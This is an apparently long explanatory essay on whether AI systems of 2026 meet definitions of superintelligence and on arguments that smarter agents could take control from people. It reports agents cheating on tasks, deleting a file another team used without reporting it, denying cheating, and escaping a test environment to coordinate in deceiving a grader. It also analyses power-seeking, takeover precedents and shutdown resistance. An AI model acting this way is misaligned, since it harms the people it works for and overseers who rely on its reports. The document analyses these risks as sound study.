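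Physical skill is a different kind of gap. All of these tests take place on computers, so they don't measure whether a robot could repair a boiler or calm a frightened child while taking blood. Most definitions of superintelligence cover only cognitive work, so an AI could meet them without physical skill. But the gap is evidence against the claim that machines can do everything people do, and it limits what a machine could do without human help.

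### How often agents cheat

A capable agent is less useful if its owner can't trust it to do the job honestly. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without properly doing it, for example by tampering with the program that marks the work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents do this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

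The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, each of which Gray Swan ran several times.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
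| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between the leading models mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Opus 5.5, for instance, runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. But the difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too big to be chance.

An agent that cheats on 0.8 per cent of tasks, independently each time, has about a 55 per cent chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks (1 − 0.992^100). At a rate of 4.1 per cent, the chance is over 98 per cent. These figures could be too high for an ordinary office, where work may offer fewer temptations to cheat than Gray Swan's scenarios.

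The rate of cheating also depends heavily on the test. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute had caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Jaffe and Sherburn, by contrast, found no cheating in the final submissions of four leading models, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They think this was partly because they wrote the instructions and designed the tasks to discourage it.

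None of these figures shows that AI agents cheat more than people, since nobody gave human employees the same tasks. But agents can do damage faster than employees, and far more of them can act at once. Faisal reports that in July, OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic grader.

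### Which definitions the systems meet

No AI system of late 2026 is known to meet any of the seven definitions compared earlier. For most of the definitions, the evidence is strong enough to say that no system meets them.

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Not met | One exception is enough, and good researchers still judged noisy results better than Fable 5.1 |
| Bostrom, 1998 and 2006 | Almost certainly not met | Big leads over the best people are confined to a few fields |
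| Bostrom, 2014 | Depends who "humans" are | Possible for typical adults in many fields, but memory is a serious gap |
| Morris and colleagues, top level | Not met | Requires a lead over every skilled adult, including at learning new skills |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Almost certainly not met | Forecasting is undecided, and agents still need help to reach long-term goals |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Almost certainly not met | "Essentially all" tasks would have to include long projects and learning on the job |
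| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Not met | One or two results may reach this level, but the definition requires it in virtually all domains |

Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is the hardest to apply to the AI systems of 2026. The best systems are far ahead of a typical adult at mathematics, programming, diagnosis and general knowledge, but a typical adult is still better at learning a job over several months and remembering it the following year. Whether that one weakness disqualifies the systems depends on how finely someone divides the domains. If "humans" means the best specialists, the systems don't meet the definition under any division.

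The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for a result at the level of DeepMind's threshold. Alpöge and Claude proved it in about six weeks, after mathematicians had failed to do so for 167 years. But the threshold compares a machine with tens of thousands of experts working together. Mathematicians never worked on the hypothesis that way, and the AI had an expert's help. The threshold also requires the machine to outperform those experts reliably, which a single proof can't establish.

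Two alternatives to these definitions lead to similar conclusions. By Yudkowsky's standard, a system is efficient in a domain if people cannot predict any of its mistakes there. An observer who knew that Fable 5.1 rarely repeats its experiments could predict that it would sometimes mistake a lucky result for a real improvement, so it is not efficient in that domain. To have superhuman adaptable intelligence, as Goldfeder and colleagues define it, a system must be able to learn to exceed people at any task people can do. GPT-6 Astra matches people on ARC-AGI-3, which is relevant but not sufficient, because the games are only one kind of task and Astra does not exceed people at them.

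The companies' own terms are easier to satisfy. Microsoft's diagnostic system is close to the domain-specific "humanist superintelligence" that Suleyman described, at least if it only has to beat generalist doctors. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" has no threshold, so no evidence could show that an assistant falls short of it. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and tests of mathematics, coding and diagnosis can't settle whether a system does that. Settling it would require comparing AI with people across a representative sample of jobs, including the many that involve physical work.

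## The argument that less intelligent beings lose control

As of late 2026, no AI system is known to be superintelligent, but many people worry about what would happen if one were. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, calls one version of this worry the gorilla problem. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes Russell as saying that about ten million years ago, the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally produced the lineage leading to humans. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends largely on what people decide to do with forests. Russell attributes human control over other species to intelligence, so if people built something more intelligent than themselves, they might end up in the gorillas' position.

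### The argument in five premises

A fuller version of the argument has five premises:

1. People decide what happens to other species because people are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI that exceeds them in the abilities that give them this control.
3. Such AI systems will be agents that pursue goals.
4. Some of those goals will conflict with what people want.
5. A less capable party cannot keep control of a more capable one whose goals conflict with its own.

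If premises 2 to 5 are true, people will lose control. Premise 1 isn't strictly necessary, but it is evidence for premise 5.

Russell's gorilla problem is mainly an analogy. In a later essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he attributes the danger to the difficulty of specifying a machine's objectives completely and correctly, so he sees premise 4 as the source of most of the danger.

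In *AGI safety from first principles*, Richard Ngo (2020) calls his version the "second species" argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. The argument has four premises: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves; these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals; those goals will be misaligned (aimed at outcomes people don't want); and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He claims this outcome has a significant chance of happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it.

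Joe Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the most detailed version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability that each premise would hold by 2070, assuming that the ones before it were true.

| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands how power would help it, and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
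| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Versions that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

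Multiplying these probabilities gives about 5 per cent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Unlike Ngo's argument, his doesn't require superintelligence. His premise about incentives explains why anyone would build such systems despite the danger, which the gorilla analogy leaves out.

### Whether intelligence explains human dominance

Carlsmith considers the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never decided the fate of mice. Human control over other species also has limits, and many cities have been unable to get rid of their rats.

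People may also dominate because of accumulated culture rather than better individual brains. Carlsmith notes that one person without education or help might do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. In a list of counterarguments, the research organisation AI Impacts likewise attributes human dominance to communicating and to storing information in culture and artefacts.

This objection is probably right about history, but it offers little reassurance about AI. Gorillas could never take part in human culture, whereas AI systems start by learning from much of what people have written. Carlsmith points out that artificial agents could also form groups and invent technology. Ngo expects copying and cultural learning among AIs to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If culture is what gives a species control, many AI systems that pool their knowledge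 may be more dangerous than one brilliant machine.

### Which abilities AI would need

The AI Impacts list also notes that a calculator is better than everyone at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. Premise 2 therefore has to be about particular abilities. Carlsmith names scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. AI systems in 2026 outperform trained people at some tasks in these areas, such as choosing machine-learning experiments, but the tests described earlier don't cover military or political strategy.

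In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor deny that there is a useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI. The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress than they do, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by citing a 2017 joke paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the usual arguments against superintelligence to conclude that no machine could be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, and a person standing on a train is in some sense larger than either alone, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

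The joke about the train works only if the person contributes very little. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this is true in chess, where a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine, but they think few real tasks are like chess. Even someone who adds nothing could hold off a hostile AI with help from an equally capable AI. That depends on the helper being reliable, so this objection to premise 2 partly assumes that premise 4 is false.

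### Whether AI would want power

Some very capable systems, such as AlphaFold, are not agents. Carlsmith observed in 2021 that existing systems mostly lacked planning or an understanding of how power might help them, and thought this might indicate which systems would matter economically. He still expected agents, mainly because they would be useful, and companies have since built agents that work on a task for days. Ngo adds that many training environments reinforce the pursuit of goals.

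An agent can seek power without having a drive to survive or dominate. Carlsmith makes this point in reply to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who object that people seek power because of their evolutionary history, which AI systems don't share. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on, because, in Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Money, computing power and freedom from interference also help with most goals. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

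OpenAI produced a simple example by training two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade a room with blocks and lock them in place. When the seekers started using a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room. They learned to control objects without being rewarded for it, although nobody had tried to discourage it, and Carlsmith is unsure how much planning the agents did.

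The OpenAI agents that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 are a more realistic example, since Carlsmith had listed breaking out, hacking and illicit coordination as forms of power-seeking. The agents were apparently trying to do well on the test rather than to survive, which fits instrumental convergence better than an inborn drive.

AI agents might seek power even though most people don't devote their lives to gaining it. Carlsmith thinks power is too much trouble for most people. Few would spend years building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A very capable agent might find many kinds of power about as easy to get as the cheque.

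A stronger version of LeCun's objection is that developers can train AI systems not to seek power, whereas evolution didn't try to prevent people from seeking it. Carlsmith imagines a system that is supposed to supply electricity to two towns but sometimes sends it all to one, without ever considering plans to gain more control. Its goal is faulty, but it poses no threat to humanity. He suspects that a sophisticated system like this would be hard to make, because it would have to understand how power could help it and consistently ignore that. Whether he is right is an empirical question, and Carlsmith says instrumental convergence is an empirical claim too.

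### Whether developers can choose an AI's goals

AI companies choose the data and rewards that shape their systems, whereas gorillas' ancestors did nothing to steer human evolution. Carlsmith considers this difference a more important flaw in the analogy than the one shown by the example of the mice. It is the best reason to doubt that people will end up like gorillas.

Developers choose how an AI is trained, but this doesn't let them choose its goals. They usually reward something measurable that tends to go along with what they want. One AI, rewarded for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. Another, trained on human ratings of how well it grasped an object, learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Human raters are likely to miss more of these tricks as systems become harder to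 understand.

The wide differences between companies in Gray Swan's test of cheating suggest that developers have some, but not complete, control over how often their agents cheat. A low rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show what an agent would do if it had a real chance to gain a great deal of power.

Goals can also conflict without hostility. People who clear a forest where gorillas live usually have nothing against gorillas and just want the land or the timber.

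### Intelligence and power

Premise 5 is false if it means that the more capable party always gains control. The most intelligent people do not rule the world, and a board of directors can dismiss an engineer whose work none of its members understands.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence for predicting what AI will do to the world. Modern people are biologically almost the same as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and technology have made them far more powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that this is possible and concentrate on giving the systems good goals.

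Intelligence is different from power, but this weakens the argument less than it seems to. A brilliant physicist may be bad at politics, but the abilities on Carlsmith's list include strategy and persuasion, which people use to gain power. Differences in intelligence between people are also fairly small, and an AI system, unlike a person, could make a thousand copies of itself. And people may simply give AI systems power, since an agent that can spend a company's money is more useful than one that can only recommend how to spend it.

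Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to limit the loss of control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good for business. That seems right for systems that fail often and visibly, but it is less convincing for a system that works well for years and serves its own goals only when the stakes are high enough. People could also lose influence peacefully, by coming to depend on systems they can't replace.

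Premise 5 therefore depends on how far ability can make up for having few resources at the start.

### When small forces conquered large empires

Daniel Kokotajlo's essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, describes three commanders who defeated much richer and more populous opponents.

| Commander | Own force | Opponent | What helped | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
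| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons | Aztec empire of several million people | Smallpox and at least 80,000 allied warriors | Took the capital within about two years |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 soldiers | Inca empire, larger than the Aztec one | Epidemic, civil war and some Inca generals | Captured the emperor quickly, but full control took until 1572 |
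| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 men | Wealthy states around the Indian Ocean | Better ships, local allies and reinforcements from Portugal | Held strategic ports rather than whole empires |

Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. He then defeated a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him, and recruited the survivors. He suffered heavy losses when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, but he returned with a coalition. In the final assault, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 allied warriors, so the Spanish made up roughly 1 per cent of the army or less.

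Kokotajlo thinks technology only partly explains the conquests, since Albuquerque's enemies sometimes had more cannons than he did. He also credits the conquerors with better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from experience. Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI might take over with only a moderate advantage in technology and cunning.

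A reader objected that disease was the main cause, citing books by Charles Mann, Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In Africa, where people had immunity to Old World diseases, Europeans made no comparable conquests until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo first conceded that such takeovers might require a time of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he repeated that his overall opinion had not changed.

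Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic, so disease can't explain all three cases. But his conquest was also the most limited, and the contrast with Africa is good evidence that Cortés and Pizarro would have had a much harder time without smallpox.

Nearly all of Cortés's final army came from peoples who opposed the Aztecs, so one could also describe the war as a local uprising with Spanish help. In *The Aztec Empire*, Gardiner treats the empire as a case study in hegemony and defection. Much of the evidence for the conquerors' superior cunning comes from Spanish accounts, which Gardiner warns portrayed the conquest as a just war and the native population as childlike.

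Cortés had local allies, which makes the conquest less remarkable as a military feat but more relevant to AI. The Tlaxcalans joined him to defeat an enemy, and the Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the region. Kokotajlo imagines a similar war between two groups of people, in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas are evidence that a small force can overcome a much larger one, but the Spanish were not more intelligent than the people they conquered. The advantages that mattered were experience, weapons, disease and divisions among their opponents. An AI would need some equivalent of these, and greater intelligence is only one way it might get them.

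### Chess with a handicap

Chess is a cleaner test because the stronger player can start without a piece. By the usual count, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, so each side starts with 39 points, not counting the king.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. He put his own Elo rating at about 1,100, Magnus Carlsen's at 2,853 and Stockfish's at about 3,550, which would give him roughly one chance in 1.3 million of beating Stockfish in a normal game. When Stockfish started without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. He won about half the games when it had no bishops and about 2 per cent when it was missing a rook, and he lost every game when it was missing only a knight.

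He tried to avoid big mistakes and exchange pieces whenever he could. An extra queen gave him 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more. He concluded that a large enough advantage in resources can defeat any amount of skill.

Stockfish isn't designed for handicap games, though. The developers of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, trained a neural network specifically for them. Their *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes its match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two according to The Spectator's *Man and machine*. The other results below come from *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

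| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time for each player | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Leela won 14, drew 2, lost 2 |
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 7, drew 5, lost 2 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Leela won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
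| Rook | Club players to international masters | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Masters and grandmasters | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong came out ahead, by 20–14 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet, which is faster than blitz | Drawn match |

Leela avoids exchanges and keeps the position complicated. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project, points out that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 than 5 to 4, whoever the opponent is. In the Jerusalem tournament, players who started with an extra rook won only with accuracy scores of at least 97 per cent, and some lost despite scoring more than 90.

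These results weaken titotal's reassuring conclusion without refuting it. Some handicap is always big enough, but the necessary size depends on whether the engine has learned to play at a disadvantage. Before Leela's matches, titotal found a report of a grandmaster winning about 80 per cent of his games against the engine Komodo when it started without a knight. Lenderman and Nakamura then lost badly to Leela with the same advantage. A margin that is safe against one system may be far too small against another.

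Leela's advantage also shrinks greatly when its opponents have more time to think. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in blitz but only 2,321 when its opponents had 90 minutes. That difference is nearly as large as the one between Carlsen and an ordinary master. Kaufman estimates that in long games a player rated about 2,600 would be evenly matched with Leela if Leela started without a knight, so the best humans should still win at that handicap.

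Extra resources also help more when their owner knows how to use them. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old. Likewise, people might get little use out of their armies and factories against an AI whose plans they didn't understand.

Chess may understate or overstate an AI's chances against people. It has no secrets, new inventions, recruits or betrayals, and titotal thinks all of these would favour the more intelligent side. But a rogue AI might start at a much greater disadvantage than a player without a queen, because it would depend on people for electricity and computers. This disadvantage matters most if people catch the AI early. One commenter replied that a deceptive AI would hide until it was sure to win, so discovering the conflict in time would itself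 be a contest of intelligence.

The chess players also had to play alone. A player with an extra queen who let Stockfish choose the moves would almost certainly beat Leela. In a real conflict, people would presumably use their own AI systems, and titotal suggests that a weaker but more controllable AI might help them defeat a stronger one.

### Which premises matter most

Premise 5 is plausible only in the weaker form that a party far better at gaining and using power will probably prevail over its opponents if it starts with enough resources. The chess results support this, and the conquests show that surprisingly few resources can be enough when the other side is divided. Neither shows how much an AI would need.

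Premise 4 matters just as much, because greater ability is no threat if it reliably serves people. Carlsmith gives his lowest probabilities, 40 per cent each, to premises that correspond roughly to 4 and 5. Treating his first two premises as certain would raise his original estimate only from about 5 to 10 per cent, while doubling both of the lowest probabilities would raise it to about 20 per cent.

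The argument doesn't require AI to surpass humans in every domain. Carlsmith's version requires only that AI outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, and he says he has never heard of a threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger. The chess program Leela can beat a grandmaster even though it can do nothing else, because winning at chess takes only skill at chess.

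A gap in an AI's abilities protects people only if they can exploit it. An AI that couldn't write limericks, for example, would be no easier to stop. One that couldn't repair a power station would depend on people for electricity, but this would give them little control if it could pay or persuade someone to do the repairs. An AI that surpassed people in every domain would leave them no gaps to exploit, but they could lose control well before that if they couldn't exploit the gaps that remained.

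## What could let people live safely alongside smarter agents

The gorilla problem is based on one relationship between species, and the weaker species has fared better in others. People are far more intelligent than bees, jellyfish and plankton, and all three still exist in vast numbers. Unequal species live together for three main reasons: they benefit each other, they would lose too much by fighting, or the stronger one takes no interest in the weaker.

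### How unequal species coexist

Bees pollinate crops, which gives people a selfish reason to protect them. Mutual benefit can even restrain predators. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, mention small cleaner fish that swim safely into predators' mouths to eat debris from their teeth. In Ethiopia, wolves walk among gelada monkeys without attacking the young, apparently because the monkeys help them find rodents.

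One group may tolerate another because eliminating it would take too much effort. Jellyfish offer most people nothing and sometimes sting them, but swimmers just get out of the water because killing every jellyfish would be far more trouble. Criminal gangs often divide up a city for much the same reason. People rarely think about plankton, but indifference protects a species only until the stronger one wants its habitat.

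These cases suggest that a weaker species is safer when it is useful, hard or risky to attack, or out of the way. People can also try things that no bee can, such as writing laws or designing the stronger party's motives. The cases are weaker evidence that a powerful AI would probably leave people alone whatever its goals. Few relationships between species end in extermination, and greater ability makes cooperation and avoidance easier as well as violence, but the species around today are the survivors. Mammoths and giant ground sloths died out after people reached their territory, and people resemble those animals more than they resemble plankton, because they take up a lot of land and energy that an AI could use.

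### Trade

The economic principle of comparative advantage suggests that people could stay useful to AIs that were better than them at everything. Suppose an AI and a person can both make two goods, A and B. Even if the AI makes both faster, it could gain by getting A from the person in trade, as long as the person gives up less B to make each unit of A than the AI would.

| | Output in an hour | What one B costs to make |
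|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 A or 100 B | 1 A |
| Person | 1 A or 2 B | Half an A |

The person gives up less A than the AI does to make each B, which economists call a comparative advantage. If they agree on a price of 0.75 A per B, the person can spend an hour making 2 B and sell them for 1.5 A, instead of making 1 A. The AI gets 2 B for 1.5 A instead of giving up 2 A to make them, so both gain.

But the AI will never trade more than 1 A for a B, so the person can get at most 2 A an hour. That limit would stay the same if the AI became a thousand times faster at making both goods, and would rise only if the AI improved more at A than at B. For example, an AI that could make 1,000 A an hour but still 100 B would trade up to 10 A for each B.

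A wage of 2 A an hour may not be enough to live on. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If the AI needed the same power and had spare chips, it could make 2,400 A with a day's supply. A person who earns 20 A in a ten-hour day could not outbid it for that energy, let alone for the land to grow food.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* makes a similar argument against the hope that AIs will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10^−10 of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the luxury-goods magnate, is $77, and Arnault's wealth doesn't mean that he will give anyone $77. A stranger also couldn't get $77 from him by selling him a biscuit that he can buy for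 less elsewhere. Yudkowsky adds that comparative advantage didn't save horses from the glue factory after cars arrived, because a horse's work isn't always worth the cost of its hay.

Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that the solar system's size makes people safe, which is all he intends. But people already have Earth's sunlight, so the AI would have to take it from them. Arnault also doesn't take $77 from strangers, and generosity isn't his only reason.

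Salib and Goldstein cite a reply by the economist Noah Smith, which depends on what AIs are short of. If they are short of chips, they will want to save the chips for their most valuable work and hire people for the rest. People don't need chips to live, so AIs could pay them with energy or vaccine formulas. But Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs short of energy would do better to take over the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark", though they suggest that very capable AIs might end the shortage by inventing fusion reactors. That would help for a time, but a growing AI economy would presumably keep building chips until energy or land ran short again.

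Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that computers can do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power keeps growing. Computers eventually take on all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy, though people may still do some of it too. An hour of a person's work then earns

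wage = *A* × CEU,

where CEU (compute-equivalent units) is the computing power needed to do the same work, and *A* is the output that one more unit of computing power would add. In the earlier example, the AI needs 72 seconds to make the 2 B that a person makes in an hour, so the person earns what the AI could make in 72 seconds, which is 2 A. Some work, perhaps in hospitality or literature, might stay entirely human, but it would pay less than the formula gives. If it paid more, companies would automate it.

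Labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the economy's computers could eventually perform 10^54. Even at the higher figure, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10^26 of that computing power.

Wages need not fall in absolute terms, though. Restrepo argues that total wages can't end up lower than they started, because workers as a group could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before. He acknowledges that this argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for scarce land and energy. He responds that AGI would help expand the supply of both, and that people own the land, so their combined income from wages and rents would still rise.

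Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. He uses a standard formula,

*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b* × *W*^*c*, with *a* + *b* + *c* = 1,

where *Y* is output, *A* is technology, *L* is labour (including AI labour), *K* is capital and *W* is land. If labour and capital both grow by a factor of *n* while land and technology stay fixed, wages change by a factor of *n*^(−*c*). With *c* at 0.1, a thousandfold expansion would halve them. Better technology could outweigh this for many years, but not forever. Growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Barnett guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive within twenty years, and a two in three chance within a hundred. He is not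 predicting starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

Restrepo and Barnett disagree about wages, but on both their accounts people's living standards could depend more on what they own than on what they can do. Unlike horses, people can own property. Someone with land and shares in a chip factory could live very well without working, as long as nobody took those assets away.

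### Law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry more about the legal system than about what AIs value. In *Prefer law to values*, he compares the future to retiring abroad. A sensible retiree would want low prices, good company and protection from theft. They would not look for a country whose people were stupid or sickly, or study surveys of local values. Hanson expects people to have few skills to sell once AIs are vastly more capable, but in such a rich economy, their savings could still buy a comfortable life if AIs respected their property.

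Sufficiently powerful AIs could ignore the law. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a response to Hanson, says that taking someone's property would seem worthwhile to them only if the property, minus whatever they would lose by taking it, were worth more to them than anything its owner would produce with it. People with large savings and little to sell would be obvious targets.

Hanson replies that today's workers could rob retirees but don't. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* recommends letting uploads, which are copies of human minds running on computers, live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. If AIs also relied on those institutions to settle disputes among themselves, an AI that helped rob people would put its own property at risk, because the others might rob its group next. This argument is stronger than it first appears, and the response to Hanson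 describes a partial change of mind. But the comparison with retirees is imperfect, because workers expect to retire one day and usually care about someone who already has, while AIs will never become human.

Legal systems have also survived the robbery of a minority. Salib and Goldstein mention Edward I, who expelled England's Jews in 1290. The Crown took over the debts owed to them, and English property law carried on for everyone else. Other owners could tell that they didn't belong to the targeted group. AIs could tell just as easily that they weren't human, so Hanson's protection depends on mixing human and AI property and business so thoroughly that nobody could rob one group without harming the other.

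AIs might also change the law instead of breaking it. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to be subject to law in practice and to use contracts and courts for their own purposes. If they came to write the law too, they could lawfully tax land so heavily that no person could afford to keep it.

### Peace through small contracts

Salib, a legal scholar, and Goldstein, a philosopher, have a more specific proposal for AIs whose goals conflict with people's. They argue from human safety and leave aside whether AIs deserve rights. In the conflict they describe, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack by people can mean switching the AI off or retraining it.

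| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if it doesn't. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had done nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma from game theory. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off. A treaty wouldn't be credible either, because whoever broke it could destroy the courts meant to enforce it.

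Courts can enforce small contracts. An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each deal is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

| | AI attacks | AI keeps trading |
|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People keep trading** | People 0, AI 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

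Trading is now the best response to an opponent who trades, but attacking is still the best response to one who attacks, so peace requires each side to expect it from the other. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when harmed, which corporations already have. They would not give AIs rights to privacy, to improve themselves or to copy themselves freely, because any of these could suddenly or secretly change the balance of power. AIs would also lose their rights if they used their wealth to become more dangerous.

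Salib and Goldstein don't account for players valuing later deals less than earlier ones, and say that doing so would generally just mean more deals were needed. This is too optimistic. If each deal is worth a fraction *δ* of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, an AI that discounted the future by more than about 20 per cent a year would do better to attack, however long the trading could have lasted. The exact threshold depends on the illustrative payoffs, but peace always requires the players to give some weight to future deals.

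It also becomes less attractive as the AI grows stronger. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that either side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources from fighting, so both prefer a peaceful split that gives each of them more. If the AI instead had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it could expect 79.2 per cent from fighting, and people only 0.8 per cent. Some peaceful splits would still be better for both sides, but they include splits that leave people with barely 1 per cent. If the AI could win without destroying anything, no split would be better than war for both sides.

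The AI's gains from trade might also shrink. Restrepo points out that when one trading partner is much bigger than the other, the bigger one makes both goods and so sets their relative price. In the earlier example, a B would then trade for 1 A. The person would earn the full 2 A, but the AI would gain nothing, because it could make a B itself by giving up the same 1 A. Salib and Goldstein argue that more capable AIs often gain more from delegating work, because their own time is worth more. That holds if AIs improve faster at some tasks than at others, but not if they improve equally at everything.

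Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail with an AI that could win quickly, with few resources and without damage, and they limit it to AIs of "moderate power". It is therefore more promising for the first dangerous systems than for a superintelligence far above DeepMind's threshold. The AXRP podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) also discusses whether companies could profit from making AIs with rights, since a company that can't keep what its AI earns has little reason to train one.

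### Care

AIs that valued people for their own sake would have a reason to protect them even when the AIs gained nothing from it. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He expected that attempts to keep smarter systems submissive would fail because the systems would find ways around them. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother.

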